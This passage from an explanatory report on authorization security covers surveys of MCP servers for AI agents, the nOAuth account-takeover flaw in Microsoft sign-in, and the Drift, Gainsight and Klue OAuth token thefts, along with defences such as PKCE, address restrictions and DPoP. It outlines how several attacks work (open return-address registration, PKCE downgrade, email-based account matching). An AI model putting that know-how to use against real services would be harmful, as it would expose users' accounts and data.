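If an agent used three servers drawn at random from this list, the chance that all three required a credential would be about 21%. But users don't pick servers at random, and many of the open ones may have nothing to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers (they don't give its size), and most looked like tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer-records system meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

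The figures for servers that asked for a credential should also be read with caution. Among the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, 32 required no authentication. Another 387 duplicated other entries, for example because one operator ran several copies of a server. The number of separate deployments is therefore probably well below 7,973. The search engines also miss many servers behind firewalls or on private networks.

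Zhou and colleagues then tested how the OAuth servers handled logins. They limited the test to servers that let applications register automatically, because registering manually at each one would have taken too long. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised automatic registration. After removing 387 duplicates, 32 servers without authentication, 573 that they could not test and 7 that behaved abnormally, the researchers had 119 left.

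All 119 had at least one confirmed flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although their counts by type add up to 335.

| Missing or weak check | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Restricting where a newly registered application can receive login codes | 114 |
| Insisting on PKCE | 81 |
| Showing the user where the code will go | 72 |
| Matching the return address to the registered one | 28 |
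| Confirming that the application has registered at all | 12 |
| Using PKCE in the server's own login at the next service | 12 |
| Detecting changes to return information during a two-part login | 7 |
| Accepting each code only once | 6 |
| Tying the login reply to the request with an unpredictable value | 3 |

Researchers confirmed each flaw by hand. Their software had raised 379 alerts, 54 of them false, and they found one flaw it had missed. They stopped before any step that would have exposed real users' data.

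The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey and are not typical. They all offered automatic registration, the feature with the most common flaw. The filter also removed 316 servers whose strict company access controls kept the testers out, and these were probably among the better protected. The result shows that flaws are very common among servers that let strangers register, but it doesn't show how common they are among all OAuth servers.

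All nine types of flaw concern how an application obtains a token. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a server would later refuse a token that had expired, was meant for a different audience or had insufficient scope. A server could therefore pass all nine tests without enforcing the limits in the agent's token.

### Registering an application

Before a user can approve an AI application, the issuer must identify the application and have an address for sending the temporary login code. In ordinary OAuth, a developer usually registers the application by hand and lists its return addresses. Manual registration doesn't suit MCP, because an application may connect to servers that its developer has never heard of. The March 2025 rules therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which the application sends its name and return addresses to the issuer and automatically receives an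 identifier.

Automatic registration is safe only if the issuer limits the return addresses it accepts. The rules left that policy to each operator, and at 114 of the 119 servers anyone could register any return address anonymously. When a user approved a login, the resulting code could therefore go to a stranger. This fault accounted for seven of the nine entries that Zhou and colleagues obtained in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

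The November 2025 rules recommended a replacement, the Client ID Metadata Document. The application's developer publishes a file on a website, and the file's web address becomes the application's identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the issuer to confirm that the identifier in the file matches its web address and that the file lists the requested return address. A stranger can't add a return address to the file without control of the website. The protocol's proposal for the change describes this as trust that flows from the application's domain.

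This method is weaker for applications on the user's own computer, because they receive the code at a local address that another program can also use. The Model Context Protocol rules therefore require the issuer to show the user the host name of the return address, and they recommend an extra warning for local addresses. In the survey, 72 of the 119 servers did not show the return address, so users could not notice a wrong one.

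The July 2026 version deprecated dynamic registration, but under its new policy, deprecated features remain for at least twelve months. Until dynamic registration is removed, a client that follows the recommended order tries manual registration details first, then the published file, and then dynamic registration if neither is available. An issuer that keeps dynamic registration for older applications has to restrict the return addresses itself, while an issuer that turns it off prevents some of those applications from connecting. Publishing a better method therefore doesn't protect users of an issuer that still accepts dynamic registration without restrictions.

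### Tying a code to its requester

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) is a safeguard that uses a secret the client makes up before login. The client first sends the issuer only a hash of the secret, which nobody can use to work out the secret itself. When the client later exchanges the authorization code for a token, it sends the secret, and the issuer checks that it matches the hash. MCP depends heavily on this check because many AI applications run on users' own devices, where they can't keep a permanent password hidden.

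At 81 of the 119 servers, the issuer accepted a login request without a fingerprint or allowed an older method that sends the secret itself instead of the fingerprint. Like other missing checks, this one goes unnoticed in normal use.

The rule that clients must refuse issuers without PKCE doesn't solve this problem, because an issuer may announce support for PKCE and still accept requests that lack it. The weakness is also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of OAuth providers in which a similar downgrade worked against 43% of those that supported PKCE. They recommend that issuers refuse every request without a fingerprint, so that the party handing out the token does the check.

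### Logins that pass through two organisations

Of the 119 servers, 81 connected to another service that needed its own login. For example, if an outside developer runs the booking tool's MCP server, that server acts as a service to the agent and a client of the booking company, and it has to keep the two logins tied to the same user.

Twelve servers required PKCE from the AI application, so the agent's side of the connection looked well protected. But they left PKCE out of their own login request to the next service.

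After the second login, the server has to send the user back to the application that began the first one. Forty servers stored that application's address in a field that passes through the user's browser, where somebody could change it. Seven of them used the address without checking that it was still the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the address on the server and sending only a meaningless reference through the browser.

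Zhou and colleagues regard such faults as failures of coordination between separately run systems. That is a reasonable description, particularly of the first case, where each organisation can test its own login page but neither sees the whole path. Missing checks can also combine. One server, which let AI tools edit a customer's documents and projects, accepted altered return addresses and did not require PKCE. The researchers judged that the two gaps together made account takeover possible.

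### Checking once and serving any caller

A server can obtain its credentials properly and still let the wrong party use them. Suppose the booking tool's MCP server asks the user to sign in when it starts and keeps the credential in memory. If it doesn't check who sends each later request, any program that can reach it can change a booking. This makes the server a confused deputy, because it applies one user's authorization to every caller.

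Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this fault caller identity confusion. They examined the code of 6,137 MCP server projects and reported that 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, cached or reused authorization. But their breakdowns by category and popularity cover only about 5,400 projects, and the same 2,846 are about 53% of those.

Their software traced the path from each tool to any sensitive action, such as running a command, opening a file or contacting another service. It then searched that path for a check that applied to the current caller. When the code left this unclear, the researchers ran the server locally and called the tool to see whether it would reject the call. In their evaluation, the authorization analysis missed 8% to 10% of the cases it should have detected and had a false-positive rate of 4% to 5%.

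Their breakdown distinguishes three faults, and some projects had more than one:

- 1,279 projects had tools with no authorization check.
- 242 had tools that checked once, stored the result and reused it.
- 1,639 had tools that made some check while running but relied on remembered information or applied the check inconsistently.

Servers with no check are therefore only part of the problem, because many of the insecure projects do have a login step in their code. Huang and colleagues found servers for the workplace chat service Slack and for Amazon cloud-cost data that signed in at start-up with powerful credentials and then used them for every caller.

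These figures describe code, not how many running servers a stranger could reach. Many MCP servers run on one person's computer and accept no connections from the internet. A server without caller checks may do little harm there, but it becomes dangerous if somebody later puts it online. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can already send requests to a server that a legitimate user has authorized. The 46.4% therefore measures how developers write servers, and it can't be added to or compared directly with the 40.55% of live servers that required no authentication.

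Popular projects were no better. About 52% of projects with up to 50 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing website, were insecure, compared with 65% of the 66 classified projects with more than 1,000 stars. The second group is small, so the difference may be due to chance. Severe faults were less common. In a separate review of 87 MCP-related projects with more than 1,000 stars, Huang and colleagues found that 8 had authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

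The three developers with the highest number of insecure servers also had the most servers overall. About a third of their servers were insecure, which is below average, so their totals mainly reflect how much they publish. Still, one developer's habits can affect many servers at once, as a shared library can.

Huang and colleagues do not blame the MCP specification for caller confusion. Since March 2025, clients that use the authorization rules have had to send a token with every HTTP request. A server that follows those rules can tell callers apart if it verifies the token each time and keeps any stored credentials under the right user.

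As a remedy, Huang and colleagues proposed that servers create a separate session for each caller during the opening handshake and check later requests against it. The July 2026 changes removed both the handshake and the session, so a server has to establish the caller's identity from each request. This removes one place where a server might record that a connection is authorized. A developer can still keep a single powerful credential for the API and use it for everyone, because the specification doesn't cover how the server accesses the API.

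### How reliable the counts are

Security companies often assess MCP servers with scanners, programs that search code or tool descriptions for signs of danger. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested how far such results can be trusted. They built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 different servers, and got more than 37,000 of them running to observe their behaviour. Existing scanners labelled 96.89% of servers risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a hand-checked sample were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

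A vendor's claim that nearly all MCP servers are dangerous may therefore rest largely on false alarms. Halving the scanners' figure wouldn't give the true share, because one server may trigger several alerts and is dangerous if any of them is right. Scanners can also miss real dangers. *When MCP Servers Attack* describes a test in which mcp-scan, a widely known scanner, detected only four of 120 malicious servers.

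How reliable an alert is depends on what the scanner has to recognise. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a researcher reviewed 294 alerts from the study's own scanner and found 56% correct. When the fault had a simple pattern in the code, such as passing on a caller's token, 79% to 93% of alerts were correct. When the scanner had to work out how a program would later use a value, only 17% to 24% were. That second group included failure to enforce broad scopes, so scanners seem least reliable on the kind of check that an agent's limits depend on. One person made all the judgements, so these figures may contain some error.

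Better tools may narrow the gap. In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a new scanner produced 150 reports on a sample of 100 servers, and the researchers confirmed 124. An older scanner produced only two reports on the same servers, both false. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence, since the researchers designed the new scanner.

Scanners for agent skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent, show similar disagreement. *After the Party* (2026) compares three of them on 61,990 listings. At least one scanner flagged each of 24,148 listings, but all three flagged only 446 of them. Companies that use different scanners could therefore report very different numbers.

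### Newer measurements and how much servers are used

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, contacted live servers in July 2026. He used eleven sources, including software directories and internet search engines, to confirm 640 servers, and tested 414 of them. Of those, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, so the share with no authentication at all may be lower. Zhou and colleagues' comparable figure would be about 70%, counting both open servers and those that used fixed keys.

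The remaining difference may come from how the two studies were done rather than from servers getting worse. Padilla used different sources and a much smaller sample, and his tests involved calling tools, which is easier on servers that accept unknown callers. He also found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including some that let a caller interfere with a database or reach a server's internal network. The July measurements were taken in the month the latest MCP rules appeared, so they can't show whether those rules have helped.

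The population also changes quickly. Of the servers Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared by the next, three days later. He attributes this to developers who put servers online without a security review. The turnover also fits the earlier finding that many open servers are tests or demonstrations. An employer's list of checked servers can therefore soon be out of date.

None of these surveys weights servers by how often agents use them. Huang and colleagues come closest by comparing GitHub stars, but stars measure developers' interest in a project, not the number of requests it handles. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, a fourfold increase during the year. Downloads don't show where agents send their requests either, since one developer may download a kit many times and one server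 may handle millions of calls.

Weighting servers by use could change this share considerably. Suppose 90% of requests went to large companies' servers that all required a token, and the other 10% were spread evenly over servers like those in Zhou and colleagues' survey. Only about 4% of requests would reach a server that required no credentials, even though 40.55% of the surveyed servers required none. Measuring the real share would require traffic records from AI applications or from the organisations that run agents.

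## "Log in with Microsoft": one check repeated by every business application

Researchers could look for missing checks in MCP servers partly because many developers publish their code. Most business applications are closed-source software as a service (SaaS), which a vendor runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. Many have a "Log in with Microsoft" button. Microsoft confirms who the user is, and each application then looks up that user's account in its own records. Some applications search by email address, even though an administrator at one organisation can set a user's address to one that belongs to someone outside it. This flaw, called nOAuth, lets an attacker open another person's account without their password.

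### Which fields identify a person

Microsoft's sign-in service is Entra ID, formerly Azure Active Directory. Each organisation that uses it has a tenant, a separate directory that its own administrators run. When somebody signs in to an application, Entra ID sends the application an ID token, a signed list of facts about the user. OpenID Connect, a standard that adds sign-in to OAuth, defines the token's format. *Getting Developers to Follow Standards is Easy and Other Lies We Tell* (Woodruff, 2025) compares a genuine user's token with an attacker's, and the invented records below follow the same pattern.

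Suppose Ines works at a company called Birchwood and uses a booking tool. An attacker sets up a tenant, creates a user in it, and enters Ines's address in that user's email field.

| Field | When Ines signs in | When the attacker signs in | Safe for finding the account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | Entra ID, tenant 4410 | Entra ID, tenant 9027 | Yes, together with the subject |
| Subject (sub) | k7Qd2 | w3Rx8 | Yes, together with the issuer |
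| Tenant ID (tid) | 4410 | 9027 | Yes, together with the object ID |
| Object ID (oid) | 615 | 208 | Yes, together with the tenant ID |
| Preferred username | ines@birchwood.example | admin@larkhill.example | No, because it can change |
| Email | ines@birchwood.example | ines@birchwood.example | No, because an administrator can set it |

If the booking tool looks up tenant 4410 and object 615, it finds Ines's account. For tenant 9027 and object 208, it finds nothing and treats the attacker as a new customer. But if it looks up the email address, it finds Ines's account in both cases.

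Entra ID signed both tokens for the booking tool and neither has expired, so the tool can check the signature, audience and expiry correctly and still let the attacker in. Limits on Ines's agent don't contain the damage either, because the attacker signs in as Ines and can do everything she can in the tool.

Entra ID requires an organisation to add a record to the Domain Name System to prove that it owns a domain. It doesn't require this proof for the email field, because a tenant can include guests whose addresses belong to other organisations. The OpenID Connect standard therefore tells applications to identify users by the issuer and subject. In *Microsoft Advises App Developers About 'nOAuth' Attack Route*, Mackie (2023) quotes Microsoft's standards expert Pamela Dingle calling identification by anything other than the subject "non-compliant".

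### Earlier mistakes with sign-in tokens

Developers were misreading sign-in messages long before nOAuth. *Signing Me onto Your Accounts through Facebook and Google* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2012) reported eight serious flaws in sign-in systems, including those of Facebook, PayPal and Sears. Each flaw let an attacker sign in as the victim. The researchers had no access to the companies' code, so they studied the messages that passed through the browser.

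One flaw affected websites that accepted Google accounts. These sites asked Google to sign certain fields and assumed that it always would. Sakimura, one of OpenID's designers, explained that the request was unsigned, in a reply that also accused the paper of some confusion. An attacker could therefore remove a field from the request and later supply a false, unsigned value for it.

Two years later, in *OAuth Demystified for Mobile Application Developers*, Chen, Pei and colleagues examined 149 popular mobile apps that used OAuth and found that 89 of them (59.7%) had implemented it incorrectly and were open to attack. One of these, Friendcaster, accepted any Facebook token sent from a user's phone, even one issued to a different app. Its developers believed that Facebook tied each token to one app and checked this on every call, but as with the Google flaw, the sign-in company had left that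 check to the app. The 59.7% covers many kinds of mistake, so we can infer little from it about how common nOAuth is.

### Descope's disclosure

Descope, a company that sells sign-in software, reported nOAuth to Microsoft on 11 April 2023, and the two companies disclosed it together on 20 June. Descope had tried the attack on hundreds of websites and applications and found "quite a few" vulnerable, including a design application with millions of monthly users. It gave no exact counts, so its test doesn't show what share were vulnerable.

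Descope concentrated on applications that merge accounts. A user might sign up with Google and later choose "Log in with Microsoft". To avoid creating a second account, the application links the Microsoft login to the existing account with the same email address. An attacker can trigger the same merge with a Microsoft account that falsely lists the victim's email address, even if the victim has never had a Microsoft account. Descope recommended that applications email a link to the address before merging, because only the address's real owner can open it.

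Two companies that supply login systems to other developers also merged accounts without this step. This exposed all of their customers that offered Microsoft sign-in, but one fix by each supplier protected them all. Descope told the suppliers on 2 May, and both had fixed the problem by 6 May.

### Semperis's tests

In late 2024, Eric Woodruff of the identity security company Semperis tried a simpler version of the attack, in which both the victim and the attacker use Microsoft accounts. This version doesn't require the application to merge accounts, so even an application that offers only Microsoft sign-in can be vulnerable. Woodruff told SecurityWeek, in *Thousands of SaaS Apps Could Still Be Susceptible to nOAuth*, that many developers may have read Descope's account and decided it didn't apply to them.

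Woodruff started with the 1,017 OpenID Connect applications in Microsoft's Entra App Gallery, a catalogue of products that work with Entra ID. He selected the 104 that let him sign up on his own, usually for a free tier or trial. For each one, he created a "victim" account from one tenant, then tried to get into that account from another tenant. Each test took time because he had to look at the screen to see whether he had reached the victim's account or a new one.

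Woodruff found nine vulnerable applications, including a human resources platform, a construction management platform and a meeting scheduler. One vendor claimed more than 45,000 customers. In October and November 2025, he tested 38 more applications and found two vulnerable.

| Round | Tested | Vulnerable | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 104 | 9 | 8.7% | 5% to 16% |
| October and November 2025 | 38 | 2 | 5.3% | 1% to 17% |
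| Combined | 142 | 11 | 7.7% | 4% to 13% |

The lower share in the second round is not evidence of improvement, because the two intervals overlap almost completely and the rounds covered different applications.

One of the two applications found in 2025 had permission to read and send its users' Microsoft 365 email and to change their calendars and contacts. It stored tokens that gave it this access even when the user was away. After Woodruff got into his test victim's account in the application, he could send email from the victim's real mailbox. He never held the tokens and could do only what the application's screens allowed, but one application's failure to check had given him access to Microsoft 365, which had done its own checks correctly.

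### The estimate of 15,000 applications

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft nOAuth Flaw Still Exposes SaaS Apps Two Years After Discovery* (2025) reported that at least 15,000 applications were probably vulnerable. That figure assumes a total of 150,000 SaaS applications and rounds the measured rate of 8.7% up to 10%. The unrounded rate would give about 13,000.

The estimate of 150,000 applications is much weaker. Woodruff told SecurityWeek that if there were 44,000 SaaS companies and several had more than one product, a total of 150,000 "wouldn't be outrageous". That total also includes applications without Microsoft sign-in, which can't have this flaw. In his later article, he cited totals from 70,000 to more than 300,000 and supposed that half might use Entra ID. That leaves 35,000 to 150,000 applications. If 4% to 13% of those are vulnerable, the count is between 1,400 and 19,500.

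Even this range depends on the tested applications resembling the rest, and Woodruff didn't choose them at random. The first round excluded applications sold only through a sales team. They may be safer, because large customers question their vendors about security, or less safe, because many are old. Woodruff now says the total is impossible to quantify.

Semperis sells identity security, so it benefits when companies worry about flaws like this one. Its press release, Semperis (2025), describes the result as "nearly 10%" and also mentions the company's products. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the extrapolation and about Semperis's "severe" rating, which Microsoft disputes. It matters less for the eleven positive tests, because each had a clear outcome and some vendors fixed their applications after hearing from Woodruff.

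### What a customer can find out

An attacker who uses nOAuth signs in through another tenant, without interacting with the victim's. Birchwood can require a second login step and block unknown devices, but those rules apply only to sign-ins through its own tenant.

Birchwood could in theory notice the attack by comparing two logs. If the booking tool records a sign-in by Ines at 15:04 and Birchwood's tenant has no matching entry, somebody else may have used her account. But many SaaS vendors keep poor sign-in records or make them hard to export. Entra ID's sign-in log also omits the subject field, so Birchwood has to match entries by email address or username, and it also has to allow for clock differences. Woodruff told CyberWire's *nOAuth-ing to see here* (2025) that he had never seen anybody do this.

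Birchwood also can't spot a vulnerable application in advance. Woodruff found nothing in the Entra ID settings visible to customers that showed whether an application received unverified addresses. A label showing this would help, but it wouldn't prove that an application was vulnerable, because a safe application may use the address only to send email. Security audits and vendors' assurances are little help either. Some of the vulnerable vendors advertised a SOC 2 report, the result of a common security audit, and others told Woodruff they had fixed the flaw when they hadn't.

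The company can run Woodruff's test itself, using a second tenant and its own accounts, if its contract with the vendor allows this. If the application fails, the company can't repair the code, so it can only press the vendor for a fix or stop using the application. One vendor finished the repair within a week, although its first attempt left a gap that Woodruff found on retesting. Others never replied, and two of the original nine were still vulnerable when he last checked before the 2025 interview.

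### What Microsoft changed and what it left to developers

Since June 2023, Entra ID has by default removed email addresses with unverified domains from the tokens it sends to new applications that serve several organisations. Microsoft's *Migrate away from using email claims for user identification or authorization* lists exemptions for applications that serve only one organisation and those that had already received such addresses. Developers of new applications can turn the protection off.

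The exemption for existing applications is a fallback that avoids locking out their users, but it also leaves the unverified address available to applications that may have relied on it for years. *Potential Risk of Privilege Escalation in Azure AD Applications* (2023), from Microsoft's security response team (MSRC), stated that the company had notified the owners of applications that had users with unverified addresses. It also encouraged customers to ask their vendors whether they followed the guidance.

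Developers still have to change how their applications find accounts. Microsoft advises them to search by tenant and object ID first. If an account is still filed under an email address, the application should verify the address, then move the account to the permanent IDs. To help with this, Microsoft introduced an optional token field that shows whether Microsoft has verified the address's domain. By 2025 the field's status was unclear. Woodruff could still turn it on, but Microsoft's system then reported that it wasn't valid.

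Microsoft could go further and stop sending unverified addresses to any application. But some applications need the address to send email, and those that use it to find accounts could no longer recognise some of their honest users. Microsoft therefore classes the removal as a "breaking change". Writing for Microsoft's competitor Okta, Legel argued in *Saying “No Thanks” to nOAuth* that both Microsoft and the application's developer must act to fix the problem. SecurityWeek concluded that Microsoft can't fix it at all.

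Woodruff disagrees and proposes that Microsoft announce a date, perhaps in 2028, after which no token will contain an unverified address. Developers who need the address could request it separately after sign-in. This would stop the attack on applications that read the address from the token, though developers could still identify accounts by the address they requested. A deadline would also give vendors a reason to pay for the fix.

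Microsoft also told Woodruff in June 2025 that it could remove applications from its gallery if their vendors ignored its recommendations. It would first have to identify those applications, and although it can see which ones receive unverified email addresses, it can't see how they use the addresses. In December 2025, Microsoft rated Woodruff's latest findings as moderate and closed the case, adding that its product teams might strengthen protection in future releases. In April 2026, Microsoft was still telling developers never to use the email field for authorization, according to its text reproduced in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026).

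## Stolen Drift tokens: one theft, different outcomes

One of the applications Woodruff broke into stored tokens for its users' mailboxes, though he never obtained them. In August 2025, attackers did obtain stored tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat product for company websites. Many Drift customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own customers, and the attackers used the tokens to copy those records. Some companies lost data and others didn't. At least one was protected because its token worked only from certain places.

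### How the theft unfolded

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's cloud systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

The next stage, the thefts from Salesforce, ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's threat researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attackers counted the records of each type, then exported them in bulk. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted passwords and access keys that people had left in the text of those records, which could spread the harm to systems that had no connection with Drift.

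The security company Darktrace saw two of these thefts in its customers' data. In one, on 18 August, the attacker signed in through Drift, queried the records, apparently started a bulk export and then deleted a job, all within about a minute. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) reports that Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for human approval.

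Larsen and colleagues say the thefts did not result from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens were genuine, Salesforce was their intended audience, and the customers had allowed Drift to read the records. But bearer tokens work for anyone who holds them, so only a check on who was presenting them would have exposed the thief.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens. Salesforce (2025) also removed Drift from its marketplace and notified the affected customers. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email product to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

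Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. It could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with fixed keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service that accepted it.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, so the number that lost data may be lower. The following month, CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reported that nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed that the attack involved them.

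### Why Okta kept its data

The attackers tried to use Drift tokens for Salesforce held by Okta, which sells sign-in software, and Zscaler, another security company. CyberScoop interviewed both companies' security chiefs. Sophos (2025) and Elastic published their own accounts.

| Company | Situation in August 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Salesforce accepted the token only from listed network addresses | Attempts failed |
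| Zscaler | Had stopped using Drift in July, but the token still worked | Attackers copied customer data |
| Sophos | Used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce | Salesforce data unaffected |
| Elastic | Used Drift, including its email product | Salesforce data unaffected, one email account exposed |

Zscaler had left its token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still depended on it. The attackers used the token to copy names, contact details and the text of some support cases. Okta found a short burst of attempts to use its token in its logs, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that they failed because they came from outside its list of allowed IP addresses.

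This comparison was made after the fact, and the companies differed in more than their address settings. Okta also has a commercial interest in the lesson, since it sells identity products and used the incident to promote security standards that it helps to develop. Still, its logs are fairly direct evidence, because the attackers tried a stolen token and the address rule stopped them. Zscaler's experience supports this. Salesforce warned Zscaler that unauthorised addresses were using its Drift token, but only a week after the thefts had ended. Salesforce could therefore have blocked the thief there too if it had been told to refuse unfamiliar addresses.

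The incident is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, said the attackers "were not persistent" and probably ran a single script against every customer. They don't seem to have tried another way into Okta's data.

### An address restriction needs three parties

To restrict a token by address, a service compares the network address that a request comes from with a list of permitted addresses. Three companies had to do something before this could protect Okta:

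1. Salesloft had to run Drift from known addresses and publish them. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the list was available before the attack.
2. Salesforce had to let customers restrict access by address. Many SaaS vendors don't, so Okta can't apply the same rule to all the software it uses.
3. Okta had to enter the addresses and switch the restriction on. Older documentation from Salesforce states that address restrictions apply only if the customer has set them on a user's profile.

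The list also has to be narrow. Of the 20 attacker addresses that Larsen and colleagues published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The other two belonged to cloud companies, one of them AWS. A customer who knew that Drift ran on AWS and allowed all AWS addresses would have let that address in.

Okta got the full benefit of its restriction even though other Drift customers had none, so the benefit didn't depend on the weakest link or on an adoption threshold. The main obstacle to restricting addresses was the work involved. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't do it because they have to set it up by hand, with help from every vendor. Bradbury said it could take "days and weeks" of testing and investigation. Okta also had to route its employees' traffic through a private network with fixed exit addresses so the restriction could cover people as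 well as software.

A mistake in the list of allowed IP addresses locks out honest users. When Xappex, which makes software that works with Salesforce, moved its login process to its own servers, customers with address restrictions couldn't log in until they added the new addresses, according to its *Resolving Salesforce Login Issues Caused by IP Restrictions*. Some vendors make it easy to avoid this by leaving the restriction off. Limio's *Avoid Connected App Usage Restrictions* tells customers that many integrations relax the limits, at least for refresh tokens, to prevent disruptions when addresses change. A customer would notice a failed login immediately but might never notice the restriction's benefit unless somebody stole a token.

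### Tokens that require a key

Sender-constrained tokens address the same problem without relying on location, because the sender also has to prove that it holds a secret key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, works roughly as follows:

1. The client creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone.
2. When the client asks the issuer for a token, it includes the public key and a short message signed with the private key.
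3. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
4. With each request to a service, the client sends the token and a new signed proof. The proof names the request's destination and type, the time and the token it goes with.
5. The service checks the signature on the proof, compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token, and confirms that the proof is recent and matches the request. If any test fails, it refuses the request.

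A thief who also intercepts an old proof gains little, because that proof covers one kind of request to one destination and soon becomes too old to use.

Mutual TLS gets a similar result through the connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server uses a certificate to prove its identity. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate in the token, and the service refuses the token if it arrives over a connection opened with a different certificate. This is harder to set up when another machine, such as a load balancer, handles the encryption in front of the service, because that machine has to pass on the certificate details. DPoP avoids this problem because the client sends its proof inside each request.

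Both methods fail if the service doesn't require the proof. The fingerprint is another field in the token, so a service that ignores it treats the token as an ordinary bearer token.

Bradbury told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central issue in the Drift attack, but that depends on where Drift would have kept its private keys. According to Salesloft's summary of the investigation, the attackers also took secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts. If the keys had been among them, the attackers could have produced valid proofs. Keys in hardware that prevents copying would have been safer, although an intruder who controls a vendor's server may still be able to use them to sign requests. The intruder could also get around an address restriction by sending requests from that server.

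### Gainsight and Klue

Two more suppliers with access to customers' Salesforce data lost tokens within a year. One was Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships. On 19 November 2025, Salesforce announced unusual activity in Gainsight's applications and revoked their access. *Threat actors have reportedly launched yet another campaign* (Dissent, 2025) reproduces the notice. Okta says the attack began in late October and refers to stolen tokens for more than 200 organisations.

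FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told them in its *Cybersecurity Alert* to look for requests from a program using the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". The same name had appeared in the Drift attack, although any attacker can copy it. Okta also used Gainsight and says its controls protected it again. But Okta describes no failed attempts to use its Gainsight token, so this case provides less evidence about the address restriction than the Drift attack did.

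In June 2026, attackers stole tokens from Klue, a market intelligence platform. Huntress (2026), a security company that lost data in the attack, reports that the attackers got in with a credential Klue had created for a prototype and never disabled. They then changed the code on Klue's servers to collect customers' tokens. Like Zscaler's Drift token, the credential still worked although nobody needed it.

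Klue responded quickly. Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) reports that the activity began on 11 June, that Klue cut off access to Salesforce the next day, and that it revoked all its customers' OAuth credentials on 13 June. The corresponding delay in the Drift case was twelve days. The attackers still had time to copy business contacts, price quotes and sales messages from Huntress. Microsoft (2026) groups the Drift, Gainsight and Klue attacks together and notes that the thieves' activity often looked the same as legitimate use. Microsoft sells software that detects such activity, but Darktrace's one-minute example also suggests that detection alone may come too late.

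### What has changed since the theft

Salesforce now puts more of the work on the partners that make connected applications. *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* set a deadline of 11 May 2026 for partners whose applications are used by more than two customer organisations. These partners must use PKCE, replace each refresh token after use, let refresh tokens lapse after 30 idle days, and accept refresh requests only from listed addresses. Salesforce can suspend applications that don't comply. The partner enters the address list once for the whole application, so its customers are covered without doing anything.

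The new list applies only when an application uses a refresh token to get a new access token. Unless another restriction applies, a thief elsewhere can still use a stolen access token until it expires or someone revokes it. The theft on 18 August took only about a minute. The four requirements don't include DPoP or mutual TLS.

The Klue attack came a month after the deadline. Datadog found that the attackers had used refresh tokens in only some of the affected customers' systems. In those systems, either the list was not in force for Klue's application or the requests came from an address on it, but neither Huntress nor Datadog says which.

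Salesforce says in a separate notice that it now blocks connections from anonymising services and other high-risk addresses. This would probably have stopped much of the Drift attack, because many of the attackers' addresses belonged to Tor. It might have done less against the Klue attackers, because Huntress found a record of earlier abuse for only one of their four known addresses.

Salesforce does not require the address restriction that protected Okta. It had announced that it would enforce customers' address restrictions, but its notice now only recommends them and says that Salesforce may require them later. Each customer therefore still has to decide whether to restrict addresses as Okta did.

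Address lists also suit many AI agents poorly. Drift sent its requests from a small set of servers, whereas an agent may run on a laptop that moves between networks. Salesforce allows at most 256 addresses per application and tells developers not to use the new list for applications that receive login codes at a local address, as many programs on users' own computers do. Agents in the cloud can have trouble too. QuotaGuard, which sells fixed addresses and so benefits from the problem, warns that several popular hosting platforms change the address a program sends from, which makes the program's refresh requests fail.

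A company could send all its agents' requests through one fixed address, but a stolen token would then work for any program that could send requests through that address. Sender-constrained tokens suit agents better because a private key can stay with one agent wherever it runs, as long as every service the agent uses checks the proof that it holds the key.

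## HTTPS: how nearly every website came to encrypt

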